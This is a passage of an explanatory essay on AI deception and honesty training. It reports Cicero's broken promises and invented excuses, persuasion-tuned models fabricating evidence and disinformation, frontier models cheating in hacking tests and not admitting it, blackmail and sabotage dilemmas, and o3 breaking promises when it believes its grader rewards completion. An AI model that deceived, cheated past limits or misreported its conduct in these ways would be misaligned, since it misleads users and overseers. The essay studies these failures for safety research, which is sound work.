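This penalty applies to Cicero's move and depends on what people usually do after such a conversation, whereas the penalty for lying in an earlier section grew with the gap between a message and the truth. If people often break a certain kind of promise, Cicero's penalty for breaking it is small. For example, if the anchor policy gives the promised move a probability of 0.6 and the betrayal 0.3, the penalty is only 0.0021.

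Cicero's score estimates also don't measure lost trust. The model that produces them receives the board and recent moves but no conversation, so it gives the same estimate for an attack whether or not Cicero had promised peace. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game. The patient seller in the last section stayed honest because lying would hurt it later. Cicero's calculation includes that later harm only to the extent that the estimates capture it through the moves alone.

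*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, one of Cicero's designers, as saying that the team abandoned deliberate deception partly because Cicero was poor at judging how much a lie would hurt it later.

Increasing the weight of 0.003 would penalize broken promises more heavily, but the anchor policy predicts what a person would do after the conversation rather than recording what Cicero has promised, and another player can manipulate that prediction. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the system, gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games such messages usually follow a real agreement, so a model that only imitates people may leave Paris even if there was no agreement.

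Brown and colleagues tested a similar case. Their imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. After Russia falsely thanked England for agreeing to go to Belgium, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. If Norway still had a probability of 10%, the penalty for going there instead of Belgium would be 0.0064 at a weight of 0.003, which would do little to deter Cicero from a good move. At a weight of 0.3, the penalty would be 0.64, and Cicero would almost always follow the invented promise.

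The planner uses larger weights, between 0.001 and 0.3 before adjustments for the position, when it predicts what other players will do. At 0.3, the penalty for the betrayal in the first example would be 1.35, which is more than an entire game is worth. So the planner predicts that some players will follow through on their conversations almost regardless of what they would gain by departing from them, while it gives Cicero much more freedom to depart from its own.

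### Results against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league from August to October 2022, where it played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game and second among the 19 with at least five.

Meta didn't tell opponents that they were playing a program, and players couldn't see one another's usernames during games, so a player whom Cicero had betrayed couldn't easily recognise it in the next game. Cicero could still lose an ally within a game by betraying them, but players in the league had little of the lasting reputation that supports honesty in the economic models.

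Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He said this held even when it told players it was about to attack them, because they could then trust it when it said it wouldn't. This is a plausible account of how strong players build trust, but the published tests don't establish it.

In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%. A version with no message filters, whose dialogue model didn't see the plan, scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to their content, and that the version without filters sent more friendly messages. The imitation agents were therefore unsuitable for testing whether honesty improves scores. Against six copies of Cicero, the two versions scored almost the same.

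### The dispute over its honesty

Mike Lewis, another of Cicero's designers, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its plans at the time, although those plans sometimes changed. In a Reddit question session in December 2022, Goff wrote through the team's account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero only "lied" by accident. He said its messages reflected its plans when it sent them, but the plans later changed.

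Park and colleagues examined the published games and disagreed. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned the attack before it made the promise.

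The order of the messages doesn't prove this, since Cicero recomputed its plan after each one. It could have planned to help Germany, switched to defending England, and then switched back. A simpler possible explanation is that the dialogue model wrote a conditional promise that no plan had contained, since an intent can contain a move but not a condition such as "if anyone invades". A record of Cicero's intent at each message could distinguish these explanations from a promise that contradicted the plan when Cicero sent it, but the messages alone can't.

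It makes little difference to England which explanation is right. A human ally who changed plans twice during one negotiation and told only the enemy would get little credit for having been sincere between changes. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require the speaker to have beliefs. Lewis's claim concerns only whether Cicero's words matched its plan at the time, so the claim could be true and Cicero could still be deceptive under this definition.

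Their other examples involve different parts of the system. Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave them little control over Cicero's explanations, so the dialogue model may have produced something a person would say after an attack rather than the planner's reason.

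In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false, and a change of plan could not excuse it. The researchers knew the dialogue model invented details about its personal life and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The lie filter couldn't have helped, because the intent contained only game moves. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, but imitation of human small talk is enough to explain the excuse.

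### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they would face a program. They labeled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and flagged received messages they thought were lies. A separate program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves players made.

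| Sender and receiver | Messages that broke a promise |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% |
| People to people | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did with one another. The comparison is more reliable than the exact rates. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real broken promises, and it missed almost three in ten of the real ones. It also looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance or of an understanding two players had built up over a long conversation. The rates are shares of all messages, so they don't show what fraction of its promises each side broke.

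They also don't measure lies, because the program compared messages only with the moves at the end of the turn. Testing Goff's claim would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time it sent the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents but used them to study persuasion.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying more often, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty. In the messages people sent one another, senders admitted to 45 lies and receivers suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they recognised it as a program, or because its messages were sometimes incoherent. They also lied to it more, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to people.

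Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, was harsher in Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He said that Cicero's messages don't reflect what it is doing and that they repeat things Diplomacy players have said before. The low rate of broken promises is consistent with his assessment, because vague or irrelevant messages contain no promises to break.

Cicero's attempts to change people's moves succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other people's attempts. Copies of Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong.

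Talking seems to have contributed little to this success. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven copies communicate. The most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. If Cicero wins mainly through tactics, its victories are weak evidence of whether honesty or deception works better in negotiation.

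### What a stricter filter would change

If Meta had removed lies from the dialogue model's data as well, Cicero's messages about its own moves might have changed little, since the labels already matched most messages to the plans they described. Some false excuses and stories about other players might have disappeared, but only if the researchers had found a better way to detect them. A score based on accusations about the previous turn would probably not detect an invented phone call. The planner could still have changed its plan after each message, chosen suggestions to benefit Cicero and dropped true messages that gave away an attack.

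Filtering the anchor policy's training data would have affected the planner directly. The supplement mentions the truthful subset only for the labelling model, so the anchor policy probably learned from betrayals too. If removing them had lowered the probability of a betrayal from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty for choosing it would have risen from 0.0135 to 0.0204, and the planner would still have chosen any betrayal worth more than that.

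This filter would also have made Cicero easier to deceive. The planner uses the same anchor policy to predict other players, and a policy trained on few betrayals would predict that they would keep promises they were about to break.

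## Language models tuned to win customers, voters and followers

Meta used reinforcement learning for Cicero's planner but trained its dialogue model only to imitate people. Other researchers have used rewards to train the dialogue itself. An early example is the negotiating program in *Deal or No Deal?*, which divides books, hats and balls with a partner. Neither side is shown how much the other values each item. The researchers first trained the program to imitate people, then had it practise against a fixed copy of that version and rewarded it for the points it won. They also had it simulate how the conversation might continue before it chose each message.

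The program learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could later give them up as a concession. In one game, only the hats were worth points to it, but it began by demanding the books as well. It then accepted just the hats and scored the maximum of 10 points. The researchers describe the people in the training data as generally honest, so the program probably learned this tactic by pursuing points. The demand was misleading but not false, whereas the human opponent in that game falsely said the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

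These tactics worked much better against the imitating program than against people. The trained negotiator reached a deal in 94% of its games against the program and averaged 8.3 points. It reached a deal in only 57% of its games against people and averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the imitating program's 4.7 against people. Many people preferred no deal, which earned them nothing, to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

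### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article.

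A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou compared two ways of training on these responses, neither of which rewarded accuracy. In rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learned to imitate whichever of its two messages most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict each character's thoughts about both messages.

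The audience chose between messages from the trained and untrained versions of each model, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. El and Zou report that sales rose 6.3% alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% alongside a 188.6% rise in disinformation.

The two figures in each pair use different scales. The first is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of choices exceeded 50%. The second is a relative change in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, which was small to begin with:

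| | Choices won by trained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 54.9% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

With 1,024 test cases per task, the 14.0% increase amounts to about three more pitches and the 188.6% increase to about 32 more posts. Every customer had to buy one of two products, so the trained model could gain sales only by taking them from the untrained one, not by getting customers to buy more.

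Two of the pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from Llama with text feedback, whose sales rose by 5.9 points. The gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, but the rise in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model, Qwen with text feedback.

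### How reliable the increases are

The disinformation check flagged only numbers and other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. It could catch a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. But it would miss a false claim without numbers and flag a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere.

The wording of the misrepresentation check came from US consumer law. It tested whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the pitch was false. In El and Zou's example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The claim is unsupported but may well be true.

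Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of 100 messages, half of which had harmful content. That is good agreement, but the sample is too small to estimate how often GPT-4o wrongly flags an ordinary message. A 1% error rate would produce about ten false flags in a set of 1,024, so chance variation in those errors could easily explain a difference of three pitches. GPT-4o judged every set three times. For the 14.0% figure, it flagged 2.54% of pitches in two of the rounds, both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the other round.

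El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Untrained Llama had 7.78% of its posts flagged for disinformation in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, though the rates should have been about the same because it had learned from neither audience. That difference is larger than any increase in election disinformation that El and Zou report.

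Some results are better supported. Qwen trained with text feedback had a disinformation rate of 4.79% on social media with both audiences, compared with untrained rates of 1.66% and 2.70%. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, so chance is a less likely explanation, although some of those comparisons share a baseline. Populist language also rose in all eight, but phrases such as "take back" aren't false statements.

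Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the first audience. In the two exceptions, one for each training method, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, even though they became more popular. The same happened under both methods with the second audience. With that audience, disinformation in election speeches also didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

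### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They gave models the evidence from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 and had them argue for conviction over three rounds. They rewarded the models mainly for raising a simulated juror's estimate of how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In the prompt, they instructed the models to be honest about what they presented.

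The models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The juror's estimate started at 10%. Untrained Qwen3-4B raised it by 49 percentage points, and the trained version raised it by 86. In one theft case from before surveillance cameras existed, the trained model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance footage from a pub.

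The same language model acted as the juror and counted the inventions. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, and none of the 30 trials came from models trained on persuasion alone. Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in something as easy to check as an invented document.

The juror's instructions explain much of the result. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was always true, so the juror had no reason to doubt the confession. It could be sceptical only about the strength of the evidence, whereas an ordinary sceptic could also doubt its truth, which would give a prosecutor less reason to lie. The trained Qwen3-4B invented evidence in 73% of trials when the juror started at 50%, and in nearly all trials when the juror started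 at 10% and demanded overwhelming proof.

The models didn't always recognise what they had made up, so not every invention was a lie. Wei and colleagues showed them invented claims and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of these claims as true than earlier ones, and all versions made more mistakes when asked mid-argument. But this failure can't fully explain the models' behaviour. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting inventions, yet they used misaligned tactics about as often as before (including inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe).

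To test whether clean training data would prevent the problem, the researchers also trained some models, before reinforcement learning, to imitate 614 arguments that contained none of the misaligned tactics. This reduced the models' use of the tactics by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and the source of the arguments. Once reinforcement learning began to reward persuasion, the models quickly returned to the tactics, though those that had imitated the stronger GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than models without this preparation. The models were still rewarded for whatever moved the juror, a pressure that Cicero's dialogue model never faced.

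Other studies from 2026 give mixed results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning changed the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The training may have been too short. Deception can also emerge without reinforcement learning. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes how the bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) rewrote their own instructions as they competed for contracts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

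### Whether false claims win people over

El and Zou tested one of their models, Llama trained with text feedback, on people. In 925 choices between pairs of sales pitches, 38 participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers.

The test doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's pitches for the 49 products would have been flagged. Misrepresentation can't explain much of the gain in simulation either. Training increased the share of flagged pitches by 0.3 percentage points, so even if each additional one had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless the judge missed many misleading pitches, the model won mainly by other means, and misrepresentation was a side effect.

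A far larger experiment with people had a similar result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. For two Llama models, the researchers trained another model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, and sent the reply with the highest predicted effect out of at least 12. This made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

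Hackenburg and colleagues then told one model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Rewarding persuasion may therefore reduce accuracy by encouraging models to make more claims than they can get right. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also gained nothing from dishonesty, although their less-informed partners were mildly credulous.

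Wei and colleagues found a closer link between false claims and success. Across 8,800 arguments, inventing and distorting evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with large changes in the simulated juror's belief, though logical argument was also associated with them. The juror's instructions ruled out false evidence, so the finding is weak evidence that invention would work as well on people. Simulated listeners also differ from people in other ways. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that language models changed their opinions more often than the people they were imitating, but in smaller steps, and failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing.

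Even the people in these experiments had little chance to learn from being deceived. A real customer who orders a watch case described as silicone and receives a plastic one can return it, complain and distrust the seller's next pitch. El and Zou's participants never received a product, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants got no feedback on which claims were false. If audiences could learn, false claims would probably be less effective. But economic models suggest that learning alone wouldn't make the speaker honest, since listeners might learn to ignore true claims too.

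Complaints can change a seller's behaviour if they affect its sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acting as merchants invented product features when doing so carried no penalty, and held back when complaints damaged their reputations and reduced their sales. Merely describing this penalty in the prompt didn't have the same effect. However, the platform's rules imposed the penalty, and the study leaves the question of how buyers might learn for future work.

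El and Zou point out that customers may increasingly be language models shopping on someone's behalf. The simulated customers used to train a seller would then closely match its real ones. These shoppers would learn to distrust a seller only if their designers gave them a way to remember or look up how earlier purchases turned out.

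## Training honesty directly into language models

Researchers told many of the persuaders in the last section to be honest but rewarded them for persuading an audience. A trainer can instead build honesty into the reward or the examples a model imitates.

### A penalty for misinforming the listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models talk to one another in four tasks. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house, such as whether it has a garage, and the buyer is not told to be suspicious.

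Another language model then estimates how likely the buyer thinks each feature is. The seller's score, which Abdulhai and colleagues call belief misalignment, is

(distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) / number of the seller's messages,

where the distance is the sum of the gaps between the buyer's beliefs and the facts. Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one. The seller says "There's plenty of room for your cars", meaning on the street, and the buyer's estimate goes up to 90%. The distance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the seller has said nothing false. Like the penalty on the client's error in the lying-cost model, this score covers misleading truths as well as lies.

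Because the score is summed across features, a seller can offset a false impression with a true one. If the house has a large garden, raising the buyer's estimate of the chance that it does from 50% to 90% cancels out an equally large shift toward a false belief about another feature. The score also doesn't count mistaken beliefs the buyer already held. If a buyer arrives wrongly convinced that there is a garage and the seller avoids the subject, the buyer leaves with the same belief and the seller is not penalized.

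Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. But a measure that counts any change in the listener's beliefs, even towards the truth, reached 0.74. The raters may therefore have been responding partly to how far the speaker swayed the listener.

### How the models scored before training

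The researchers tested eight models, all now well behind the best models. The models were not instructed to deceive, but a judging model classified about 26% of their messages as deceptive. Their belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41.

The second figure is a rescaled score, not a share of messages. Before rescaling, the score is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means the conversation left the listener neither better nor worse informed, and the average conversation helped the listener slightly.

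Developers usually follow a model's initial training with instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests and, in most cases, to give answers that people rate highly. This had mixed effects on two Llama models:

| Task | 8B model: before | 8B model: after | 70B model: before | 70B model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
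| Raising money for charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuned models deceive more when deception serves the task. The house sale results fit this explanation, but the bargaining results don't. A bargainer can also gain by misleading, yet tuning halved the smaller model's score and left the larger one's unchanged.

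### What the penalty achieved

The researchers then trained the untuned 8B model on the house sale. They scored each conversation only after it ended, because a series of harmless-looking remarks can add up to a false picture. KTO and PPO in the table below are two methods of training on such scores.

| Version of the 8B model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.52 | 0.42 |
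| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitated conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitated filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| KTO, rewarded for low deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, rewarded for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for the last one. The percentage would mean little if 0.5 is the neutral point. More importantly, judging by its label, that last run rewarded only low deception, so no other reward competed with it.

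The KTO run that combined both rewards is a better test. It scored 0.29, about a third lower than the run rewarded for success alone, and was just as successful at the task. However, training on the reward for success had lowered the model's success at selling from 0.52 to 0.40, so the model had probably found little to gain from deception. The trial prosecutor in the last section, which learned to invent evidence because it worked, would be a harder case.

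Training models to imitate filtered conversations did slightly better than the combined reward and did not reduce success. Prompting models to be truthful was less reliable. It lowered the score of one large model, Gemma, from 0.48 to 0.33, but the 70B Llama model scored 0.75 with such a prompt and 0.67 without it.

The penalty and the final score were both based on a language model's estimate of the buyer's beliefs. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained model learning what affects that estimate, and a test with human buyers would help determine how much.

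### A separate reward for admitting it

OpenAI's "confessions" method, which the company described in December 2025, rewards honesty in a separate report that the model writes about its own conduct. The model first answers a request, and the trainer scores that answer in the usual way. The model then writes a confession about what it did in that answer. The trainer rewards the confession only for honesty, however bad the conduct it reveals.

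The seller from the first section shows why the separation matters. Suppose she has called a bad item "good" and earned 6, and the trainer asks whether she told the truth. If she would lose the 6 by admitting the lie, she would admit it only for an honesty reward larger than 6. But even a reward of 0.1 is enough if she keeps the 6 whatever she says.

But the separation also leaves her with the same reason to lie, so training on these rewards would produce a seller who lies to the buyer and then admits it to the trainer. The rewards don't require her to be honest with the buyer, so her first answer would become more honest only if the habit of honesty spread to it from the second.

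The separation also limits how people can use a confession. If the buyer read it before paying, he would refuse to buy, and the seller would lose the sale by being honest. A trainer who used confessions to find and penalise lies would also be penalising honesty. A developer can safely use them to measure how often a model misbehaves, or to fix a task that rewards the wrong thing, as long as the model doesn't learn to expect a lower score for what it admits.

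Somebody still has to judge whether a confession is true. This is often easier than checking a claim about the world, since the record includes what the model wrote and which tools it used. But a false claim is a lie only if the model didn't believe it when making it, and we can't tell that from the record.

### What models admit when asked

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models admit to breaking rules. It gave them hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model sometimes broke the limits, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates for the five models,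 ranging from 7.8% (37 of 475 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

When the researchers asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin summarizes this as most of them not admitting they had done anything wrong, though in many cases a model acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. AISI accepts that some of these models may have misunderstood the rules.

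A model that misread the rules isn't lying when it says it followed them. Rewarding honest confessions wouldn't change its answer, because it can confess only to what it recognises as a breach. The models' written reasoning didn't make up for the missing confessions, since it often contained nothing about the cheating.

### Examples with reasons

A trainer can also try to make a model honest by choosing the examples it imitates. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training examples for Anthropic's Claude models. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which Claude, working on its own with tools, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These tests concern misconduct in general, so they are only indirect evidence about honesty.

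Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests before the extra training. The amounts of data below are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added examples | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
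| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model behaved well in all the similar dilemmas, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from its explanations. To improve these, the researchers added an instruction while Claude was writing the examples. The most effective version described Claude as openly uncertain about the right thing to do, deeply opposed to deception, and willing to leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instruction before training, so the new model learned to reason this way without being told to.

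The advice examples are quite different from the tests. A person asks how to handle a situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. The model takes no action and uses no tools. As the last step in preparing each example, Claude rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, so the advice format alone achieved little.

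The model trained on the advice examples also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit of misconduct. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its behavior in the audit, so a developer who relied on the test alone would have thought that model much safer than it was.

One explanation is that many different rules could produce the same good behaviour. A model that sees an assistant decline to blackmail an engineer could learn to respect people, or it could learn to be careful with emails about affairs. Including the assistant's reasons helps show which lesson was intended. Anthropic makes a similar argument for training a model on documents about its principles before showing it examples of those principles in action. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems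 cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

### How far such training carries

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the same company, was less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results for the advice examples, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw poor generalisation when they trained models on test-like cases, and their successes come from a limited set of tests on older models.

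In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failings, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked only on failings that public benchmarks already measure, and many misleading answers would be harder to score.

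In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on truthfulness and other good traits improved behaviour more widely. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, after 100 training steps. The gains were much weaker on the other models they tried, perhaps because their examples weren't good enough to teach those models much or because the newer models had less room to improve.

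Choosing examples also depends on recognising the harmful ones. Cicero's lie filter covered only part of the system's training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that even data that passes a safety screen can make a model misaligned.

### Whether later rewards undo it

Developers often teach a model good conduct from documents and examples before applying reinforcement learning, which could undo the earlier lessons. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first learned from documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage after reinforcement learning, and combining the two kinds of training produced a better model.

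However, the rewards in that experiment also favoured good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in tasks that encourage it. The prosecutor models in the last section were closer to that situation, and first having them imitate clean arguments gave little lasting protection.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what reinforcement learning does without any safety training. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run aimed at improving its abilities. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, even when its developers want something else.

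A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without it.

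| What the model believed its grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Comparing the two copies matters because training on articles about honesty might make honesty more prominent in any model's reasoning. Something like this did happen, since the early version broke its promise much more often before this extra training than either of its copies did afterwards. But both copies of each version were trained on articles about honesty, so the difference between them comes from what they had learned about the grader. That difference grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

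The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Reinforcement learning had made its honesty more conditional, and a test could easily miss this if the model assumed the test rewarded honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues report the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

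They also explain why a penalty might not remove the problem. A reward-seeking model gives the same answers as an honest model while a grader is watching and rewarding honesty, so the trainer has nothing to penalise. If the trainer catches and penalises a lie, the model may learn only that this kind of task rewards honesty. The penalties and confession rewards described above could both teach this narrower lesson.

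The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. The o3 versions had also received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how long honesty would last in a model that had first been trained to be honest.

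### Why rewarded habits spread

A small calculation shows how a reward can spread a habit nobody intended. Suppose a model exaggerates in 20% of its answers. The exaggerated answers earn 0.6 on average and the others 0.5. If each round of training makes every kind of answer more common in proportion to what it earned, the share of exaggerated answers after one round is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23.

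After ten rounds it is 61%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't favor exaggeration. Detailed answers might score higher and also contain more exaggeration, much as the political chatbots in the last section became less accurate while making more claims.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of the same idea, though not on honesty, in a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers tracked patterns in the model's internal activity that correlated with high or low rewards at the start of training. These correlations were associated with the direction in which each pattern later changed, but not with exactly how much or how fast.

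The framework also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work in many tasks, if the total amount of training stays the same. A trick that works in one kind of coding problem earns a reward only there, while working out what the grader will reward can help in every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, with enough variety, this strategy beats narrower ones even if the model rarely uses it at first. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's conduct improved faster when they made its safety training more varied. Honesty might spread in the same way if trainers rewarded it across many kinds of task.

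In this calculation, the penalty's effect also depends on which lies it misses. Suppose a judge catches half of the exaggerated answers and subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each one it catches. If the judge catches them at random, exaggerated answers earn 0.45 on average, less than the 0.5 for plain ones. If the judge always misses the same kinds of exaggeration, those still earn 0.6.

| The judge | Exaggerated answers after ten rounds |
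|---|---|
| Imposes no penalty | 61% |
| Catches half at random | 8% |
| Always misses the same half | 44% |

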